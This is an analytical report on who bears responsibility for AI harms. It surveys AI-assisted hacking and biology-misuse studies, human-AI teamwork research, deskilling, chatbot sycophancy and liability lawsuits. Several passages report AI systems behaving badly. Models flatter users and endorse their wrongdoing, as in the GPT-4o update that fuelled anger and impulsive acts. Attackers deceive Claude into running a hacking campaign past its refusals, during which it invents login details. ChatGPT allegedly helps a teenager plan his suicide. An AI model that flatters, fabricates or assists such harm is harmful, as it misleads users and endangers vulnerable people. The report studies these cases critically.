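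Outside security researchers questioned how independently Claude had carried out the attack. Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that would have let others check its account or look for the same intruders. Some researchers also found it odd that the attackers had apparently got so much more out of Claude than honest security professionals could. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

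The estimate of 80 to 90% also depends on what counts as work. A person who spends an hour choosing 30 victims has done very little of the work in a campaign of many thousands of steps, but has made its most important decision. Claude didn't choose to spy on anybody. The campaign is plainly misuse by the definitions used here, and it fits Vance's comparison with a sword better than any of the incidents with testers.

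The case fits the tool view less well in another respect. The group had to deceive Claude because it would probably have refused an honest request, whereas a sword can't refuse its user. If Claude had recognised the lie, the same group with the same intentions would have needed another model or many more hackers.

### What the companies reported in 2026

The case was unusual in 2025, but by the following summer Anthropic had many more to describe. It analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them had used AI to make tools for attacks, such as malware. Because the analysis covered only accounts banned for such misuse, this figure can't be used to estimate how many Claude users are hackers.

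Anthropic concluded from these accounts that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now distinguishes the most dangerous attackers from the rest. Orchestration means organising AI and other tools to carry out the many steps of an attack together. Anthropic's earlier report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), includes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

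Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out on 10 September and covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases range from hacking and fraud to surveillance, influence campaigns, conventional weapons and biology. CyberScoop (2026) describes a Russia-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, and Chinese undergraduates producing software to exploit security flaws. It takes the report's message to be that state hackers have lost the advantage in skill they once had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) uses a more sober heading, "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

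Both descriptions may be right. An attack that state hackers have used for years is new to a small business that nobody previously thought worth attacking. But the attacks that now take less effort are also the kind that defenders know how to stop, which somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for spam filters and similar defences over restrictions on models.

The other companies have had similar problems. Atherton's list includes Google's allegation that a group used its Gemini model to build websites for text-message scams. It also includes reports that accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns to influence American debates about AI policy.

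Threat reports are limited evidence because a company can describe only the misuse it caught, and it chooses which cases to publish. It also has reasons to make its models look impressive and its safeguards look effective. The Next Web notes that only one of the September cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, and that was a case of illicit distillation (training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities). That could mean that the safeguards on those models work well, that criminals were content with cheaper models, or that people who misused the best models were better at hiding it.

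### Novices in a biology laboratory

None of these records shows how much AI added to what the criminals could have done anyway. A fraudster who used a chatbot might have done nearly as well with a search engine. Measuring the difference requires two similar groups, only one of which has AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial on the misuse that worries specialists most, untrained people producing dangerous viruses.

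The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, so they had to work out how to complete a series of tasks resembling the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. The people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

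The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success with AI would have made the two groups level, so the trial gives no reason to think that AI made people worse. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The trial can't rule out a large benefit either, because the tasks turned out to be so hard that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

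After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a reduction in success, but the estimated probability of some benefit is about 85%. People with AI also got further on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. An analysis chosen after the results are in deserves less trust than the planned one, but partial progress is informative when hardly anyone finishes.

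The participants' experiences help explain the small effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because it is easier to learn how to handle living cells by watching someone do it. On a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and novices had no way to tell. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

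At the time, then, a malicious beginner with the best available AI was still very likely to fail. This counts against inferring a dangerous level of help from the models' high scores on written biology tests. But the trial ended in August 2025, only about two weeks after participants got access to GPT-5, and OpenAI alone has since released several more capable models. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, which were one of the main obstacles. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Novices have also had another year to learn how to get useful answers from AI. The need for hands-on skill may change more slowly, so it would also be rash to assume that today's models would give most of these participants the skills of a virologist.

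The trial was also narrower than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to obtain, and didn't ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. But real attackers might work in groups, have some training or take longer than eight weeks.

### The user's intent and the developer's choices

Hong and colleagues held the user's intentions constant and varied what the user had to work with. Policy on misuse has to consider both. The annual damage from a crime is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the average damage from a success. Suppose 200 people a year attempt a fraud, one in 20 succeeds and each success costs the victim £100,000. The total is £1 million. If a new model doubles the chance of success and makes the fraud so easy that twice as many people try it, the total rises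 to £4 million, even though the fraudsters are no greedier than before.

The user supplies the intent, but the developer decides what the model learns to do, which requests it refuses, who gets access to the strongest version and how closely to watch for abuse. Stricter refusals would inconvenience honest security firms, whose requests can look just like GTG-1002's. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued, making a model more obedient can also make it more useful to criminals.

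Misuse therefore supports the popular claim much better as an account of who is to blame than as advice on how to be safe. A great deal of harm has a malicious user behind it, which is compatible with the first of the four statements but doesn't establish that all harm does. Teaching people to use AI correctly has little effect on someone who wants to misuse it. Lessons might have helped the father in Somerset recognise a fake video, but they could not have protected the girls in Tasmania, who became victims without having to use AI themselves.

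Punishment can deter some offenders, particularly classmates and local fraudsters whom the police can identify, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic could at least ban GTG-1002's accounts, because Claude runs on computers that the company controls. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has no account to ban, and the developer can't add safeguards to that copy later.

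## Studies of people working with AI

Most people use AI for harmless purposes, such as finishing a report, examining a patient or settling a quarrel. The usual advice is to treat AI as a partner whose work they check, and researchers have tested such partnerships in hundreds of experiments. The results are mainly relevant to the second of the four statements, that ordinary people can learn to use AI correctly and keep doing so. A few are also relevant to the fourth, that many correct uses add up to a good result.

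### Better than the person, worse than the best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its answer and the person made the final decision.

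The experiments used different scales, so the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, so leaving the whole task to the stronger of the two would have worked better on average.

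Two of the tasks show how this can happen. Both used the same kind of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, but they would have scored 73% by accepting every suggestion. They could have scored 69% by, for example, overruling the AI on 20 reviews in every 100, correcting eight mistakes and changing twelve right answers to wrong ones. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed separately.

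Across the experiments, the combination of person and AI beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. This is a concern for anyone who relies on human checks, because the models improve from year to year and most of their users don't. A bookkeeper whose corrections improve the results of this year's system could make the results of next year's worse, even if she works the same way.

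The results also varied by type of task. When the task was to choose between fixed options, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture, they scored 0.19 higher. Only 34 results came from creative tasks, so the true gain there could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

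A likely reason is that creative work is easier to divide. A person can supply the idea for a letter and let the AI write the routine paragraphs. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and then the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but again there were too few results to be sure. In the office with the invoices, the work might be divided this way, with the AI matching bills to orders and the bookkeeper telephoning any supplier whose bank details have changed.

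Lower average accuracy doesn't always mean less safety. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 invoices alone and makes 20 mistakes, of which 19 cost £100 each and one sends £50,000 to a fraudster. With a bookkeeper overruling it, there are 30 mistakes, each costing £100. Accuracy has fallen from 98% to 97%, but losses have fallen from £51,900 to £3,000. Most of the experiments measured things like accuracy and quality, which wouldn't show a benefit like this. Employers may also need a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons, but adding a person to a good system doesn't necessarily make its decisions more accurate.

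### The same pattern with generative AI

The AI in those experiments was mostly of older kinds, such as programs that classify pictures. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI only, in *AutoAnalysis*.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
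| Combination against the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The shortfall against the better of the person or the AI working alone looks larger than before, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out the most unusual experiments reduces it to 0.20. The estimate also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. Researchers may have been more likely to test it alone when they expected it to do well.

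AI agents carried out nearly all of the new analysis, from searching for papers to copying out the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI, from another developer, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The agents could have made mistakes that neither check caught, but the result resembles that of the 2024 analysis, which is reassuring because the two drew on almost entirely different studies. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI models it covers are probably out of date.

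In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided the work had better results on both comparisons. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that an office would gain by dividing its work. But it does suggest that how an employer arranges people's work with AI matters, along with how sensibly each person uses it.

### A chatbot and a tutor

An experiment gives stronger evidence that design matters, because the researchers decided which pupils got which software. Bastani and colleagues ran it in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum.

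One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, a similar chatbot that included material from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave pupils hints instead of the answer. All three groups then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the results for each chatbot with those of the group that had neither.

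| Group | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower scores |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The pupils with the plain chatbot apparently relied on it instead of learning to solve the problems themselves. They did better while they had it and worse once it was gone, so both they and their teachers got the wrong impression from their practice scores. Asking for the answer when stuck is the most obvious way for a pupil to use a chatbot. The tutoring version mostly prevented the harm by responding differently to such requests.

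Advocates of teaching correct use can object that nobody compared GPT Tutor with a good lesson on how to use GPT Base. Pupils who had learned to ask only for hints might have done just as well, if they had the self-control to keep doing it. The experiment also doesn't show that tutoring software teaches mathematics better than a textbook. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved more than twice as many practice problems as those without AI, but did no better on the test. The experiment covered only a few lessons at one school and used a model from 2023.

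Pupils have a reason to learn to solve such problems without AI, even though few adults do long division by hand. People who can't solve a problem are usually poor at noticing a wrong solution, and checking the answer is a large part of "using AI right". Adults can trust a calculator without that skill because calculators hardly ever make mistakes.

Teachers can fall into the same habit. FutureEd describes a draft study, not yet peer reviewed, that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a Turkish chain of private schools in spring 2025. Sungu, who worked on both this study and the earlier experiment, thinks that teachers may be using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input of their own, and that the results aren't good enough. If he is right, pupils are worse off because of what seems to their teachers a sensible way to save time.

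### Doctors on the days without AI

Experts can come to depend on AI too, and they have more to lose because they already have the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after it arrived.

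The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The drop was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

On the days with AI, the figure was 25.3%. A trial that started after the system arrived would therefore have shown AI raising detection by about three points, even though the doctors had found more before they had any AI. The drop from 28.4% before AI to 25.3% with it is small enough to be chance, but it raises the possibility that some trials of medical AI exaggerate its benefits because the doctors in the comparison group have already grown used to AI.

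The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because doctors were not randomly assigned to be exposed to it. The most worrying alternative explanation is a heavier workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer growths to find. Detection rates also fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which would happen to some extent if those clinics had had a lucky few months beforehand.

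The second group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection would be expected to rise, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per examination as before. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study as a sign that doctors learn from the system.

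Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they had to decide without AI. They would then have lost attention more than knowledge, and attention may be easier to recover.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, patients could still be better off with the system. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which it raised detection by about eight percentage points. The danger comes when the system is off or misses something, because the doctor who is supposed to notice has stopped looking as hard. None of these doctors had used the AI wrongly. Training that covers only how to operate the system wouldn't prevent this, but regular practice without it might.

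### Flattery

A doctor who misses an adenoma may find it at the next examination. When AI gives people bad advice about their private lives that is pleasant to hear, the mistake is much harder for them to notice. Researchers call a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily "sycophancy".

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including ChatGPT's GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, and found that they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had decided against the writer, but the models still took the writer's side in 51% of them.

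Reddit users can be wrong about morals, and an adviser may have good reasons to be gentler than a crowd of strangers. So the researchers also measured how flattery affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel from their past. The chatbot took the side of half of them and disapproved of what the other half had done. Those it flattered rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

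People also preferred the version that misled them. They rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only agreeing with them. In these experiments, a careful user who tried to protect herself by choosing the adviser that seemed most honest would often have chosen the one that flattered her.

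Cheng, Lee and colleagues had already reported two of the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence. Another important weakness is that the researchers compared a chatbot that approved with one that disapproved, without a neutral version, so part of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The researchers had tried neutral answers, but people often took them as approval.

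*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and its results are milder. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the flattering version didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's point of view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. This suggests that disapproval accounted for some of the earlier effect, although the two teams asked different questions.

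Their main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom talked to an assigned chatbot every other day about matters such as relationships and careers. Those given the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their contact with real people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version), but they spent no less time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask their friends and family. These effects are small, but many people will use such systems for much longer than three weeks.

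In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which. When asked which they would like to keep using, 54.6% chose the flattering one, well above the one-third expected by chance. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice. So a substantial minority wanted to hear the other side, and a developer could at least offer them the choice.

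Developers have a commercial reason not to push that choice on everybody else. They also train models partly on users' ratings, where the preference for flattery does more damage. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering than the company had intended. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to immediate "thumbs up" ratings in training.

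This is the problem of imperfect measures again, on a very large scale, because people may like an answer that isn't good for them. A user who pressed the thumbs-up button after a kind answer was giving honest feedback, as the company had asked.

The episode also shows people noticing a fault and getting it fixed within days, but they noticed because the change was sudden and extreme. The 11 models Cheng studied were ordinary products, and most people who use one have no second version to compare it with.

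### Learning when to trust AI

Much of this evidence comes from people who had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first of the two large analyses and found that most of the experiments lacked features that would help people improve, such as telling them afterwards whether their answers were right. People and AI together seem to have done better in the experiments that gave this feedback, although the paper calls this result tentative. Because the result comes from comparing different experiments, some other difference between them could explain it.

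The result is still plausible, because knowing where a system fails is more useful than distrusting it in general. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 invoice amounts and 1,000 sets of bank details. It gets 1% of the amounts and 20% of the bank details wrong, so it makes 210 mistakes. A bookkeeper has time to check half of its work, and catches every mistake she looks at. If she checks at random, about 105 mistakes get through. If experience has taught her to check all the bank details and none of the amounts, only 10 get through for the same amount of work.

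This is the best evidence here for Vance's hope that schools can teach people to supervise AI. It also suggests that lessons should let pupils work with AI, find out which answers were wrong and try again, which is probably much more effective than telling them that AI makes mistakes. Knowing the subject helps too, as the people who knew about birds showed.

General warnings have worked less well. In one of their experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the advice as worse, but the flattery affected their judgement just as much. Labelling advice as AI-generated doesn't warn people about flattery, and the researchers think lessons specifically about flattery might help. Researchers could easily test this by giving half the participants such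 a lesson before they discuss their quarrels.

Having the AI explain its suggestions made no clear difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more when they got an explanation. Generative models may give more useful explanations than older systems, which often just highlighted part of a picture. But a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying ways to push doctors to think for themselves, such as making them commit to a judgement before they see the AI's findings.

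Learning from feedback has two limits that better teaching can't easily remove. First, many tasks provide no feedback. A supplier will soon complain about a missing payment, but someone who follows a chatbot's advice not to apologise to her sister may never find out what an apology would have achieved. Second, AI systems change. A driver who has learned how a car brakes can rely on that knowledge for years, but a single update noticeably changed GPT-4o's behaviour without users doing anything. What people have learned about a model's weak points may be wrong after the next update.

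### When everybody uses the same help

Even if people learn all this and AI improves the work of everyone who uses it, the combined result can still be disappointing, because people who get help from the same few models may end up doing similar things.

In Doshi and Hauser's 2024 experiment, which Vaccaro and colleagues cite, some writers could get ideas from a language model before writing a very short story. Readers thought these writers' stories were better than those written without AI, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Each writer had good reason to accept the help, and someone who reads a single story benefits from it, but an editor filling a magazine with such stories may not.

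Hao, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among scientists in a 2026 *Nature* paper. Scientists who used AI did better individually, but their research covered a narrower range of topics. The story experiment is better evidence about causes, since ambitious scientists may be quicker both to adopt AI and to move into fashionable fields. But AI could plausibly narrow research by itself, because it works best on questions that already have plenty of data.

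Whether this is a bad result depends on how much AI helps and how much it narrows the range. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for a treatment for the same disease, each by a different route with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If AI raises the chance for each route to 15%, but all ten laboratories crowd into the four routes best suited to AI, the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.85^4, or about 48%. Patients are then less likely to get a treatment, even though each laboratory is more likely to be on a successful route. If AI instead raised the chance for each route to 25%, the chance that at least one of the four works would be about 68%, and patients would be slightly better off than without AI.

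Nobody knows which of these cases is closer to real science, so the studies don't refute the fourth statement. They do show that adding up each user's gains can't establish it. A narrower range of research is a far milder loss than the one Kulveit and colleagues fear in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though both come about through many choices that each look sensible.

Individual users can do little about this by being careful. A writer who asks a chatbot for an idea can judge whether it is good, but she can't see that the chatbot has given much the same idea to many other people. A scientist who chooses a neglected topic may be cited less as a result. Developers can see what their models suggest to all users and could make those suggestions more varied, and research funders can set aside money for questions that AI doesn't suit.

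## Court cases, liability rules and the precedent of car safety

After a death or a serious loss, a court may have to decide who was at fault, and a company that makes AI products will often argue that its product was safe and somebody used it wrongly. Judges and juries test that argument against the facts of each case. Two American cases show how they do this, one about a boy who confided in a chatbot and the other about a driver who let his car steer.

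### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He had started using it for homework and later told it about his life. In August his family sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes their complaint, which calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

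The Raines rely partly on strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody can show that it was careless. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Other plaintiffs, who sued OpenAI a few months later, listed the features they consider defective, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability and the habit of flattering users. All of these can affect someone who uses the product as its maker intended.

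OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company denied responsibility for his death, pointed to his earlier mental health problems and argued that he had misused ChatGPT, since its rules prohibit using it for suicide or self-harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else".

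The referrals to crisis services are relevant evidence, because they suggest a safeguard worked at least some of the time. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't judge what ChatGPT wrote in between. The argument based on the rules is much weaker. A suicidal teenager is one of the people least able to follow a rule in a document he may never have read. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was too extraordinary for the maker to foresee, and a company that monitors conversations for mentions of suicide has evidently foreseen that suicidal people will use its product. The family still has to show that a defect contributed to his death, which is difficult because suicide usually has several causes.

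No jury has decided the case. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with 11 others and suspended them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported. One of the newer plaintiffs, Charbel Habib, lost his 15-year-old son in April 2026. He said the family had not been worried about ChatGPT, and that his son would not have touched it if he had known of a risk.

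A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a service, and if the courts agree, the families will probably have to prove that the company was careless. An earlier Florida case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, gives little guidance. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) says the court decided that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defendants' side, says the question is still open. The parties settled before the court could rule on whether the design was defective.

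### A crash with two parties at fault

A jury has decided the other case, *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on, a feature that steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

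In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. According to 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the jury awarded about $43 million in compensation against Tesla and another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

The trial court let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. In November 2026 it told the appeals court that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Benavides's estate and Angulo argue that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court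 to overturn the verdict, or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would cut the total from about $243 million to about $172 million.

Others have joined the dispute because it affects every manufacturer. A trade association argues that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). A manufacturer that expects to pay for its customers' recklessness might improve its warnings, or it might stop selling a feature that prevents more crashes than it causes.

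The jury could hold both McGee and Tesla responsible, though people often assume that harm must be the fault of either the machine or its user. McGee was careless, so the case doesn't refute the claim that harm requires a malicious or careless user. But his carelessness didn't clear Tesla, and the two people his car hit had no control over his driving or Tesla's design.

The percentages also don't show how to prevent the next crash. Suppose drivers using such a system look away for dangerously long on one trip in 10,000, and on half of those trips the car neither gets their attention nor stops in time. One trip in 20,000 then ends in a crash. Persuading a tenth of the distracted drivers to keep watching the road would prevent 10% of the crashes. A redesign that cut the car's failures from half of those trips to a tenth would prevent 80%. Both figures would be the same even if a jury assigned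 the drivers 95% of the blame. With other numbers, driver training could be the better remedy, so choosing between them requires estimating what each would achieve.

### Rules that expect mistakes

Some recent laws require AI companies to plan for users' mistakes. Under Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. Article 3 defines such misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. This includes honest mistakes, which this report counts as accidents.

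Article 9 also requires the provider to first remove or reduce those risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then control whatever it cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Training therefore supplements good design rather than replacing it. But these duties apply only to high-risk systems, which exclude most ordinary chatbot conversations, and European lawmakers have postponed them until at least December 2027. Other articles deal with the most capable general-purpose models.

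The EU's new product liability directive covers compensation for harm. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so the product-or-service dispute in San Francisco should matter much less in Europe. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The maker can still try to rebut the presumption.

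The directive also divides responsibility differently from how the Florida jury did. If a defective product and a careless third party together injure a bystander, the maker owes the bystander full compensation but can try to recover some of it from the third party. If the victim was careless too, a court can reduce the award.

This still leaves many losses uncovered. Only people can claim, not companies. The damage covered is mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. The office whose AI agent pays a fraudster would have to rely on its contracts or on other law. In general, a maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for trained systems, because their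 developers may not know about a harmful behaviour until it does damage.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers, suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

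AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm, argue that they could not have foreseen it, or blame another person. In a California court, the office could not blame its agent for a mistaken payment, but it could blame the developer for training the agent badly. The developer could in turn blame the office for giving the agent unlimited access to the bank.

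### The case for regulating use alone

Opponents of special AI laws often argue that whatever is illegal without AI is also illegal with it. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster uses a chatbot or a typewriter, and an employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager or a program rejects the applicants. A legislature that regulates only what people do, in line with Ng's advice to concentrate on harmful applications, can leave honest users alone and doesn't have to rewrite its definitions whenever a new kind of model appears. Judges also have long experience with the existing laws.

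OpenAI is using a related argument against three Florida lawsuits that seek to hold it liable over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company replied that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Emily Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first point has some force, because libraries also contain facts that a killer could use. It is less persuasive if a chatbot responds to someone's stated plans, so much depends on what ChatGPT was told and how it answered.

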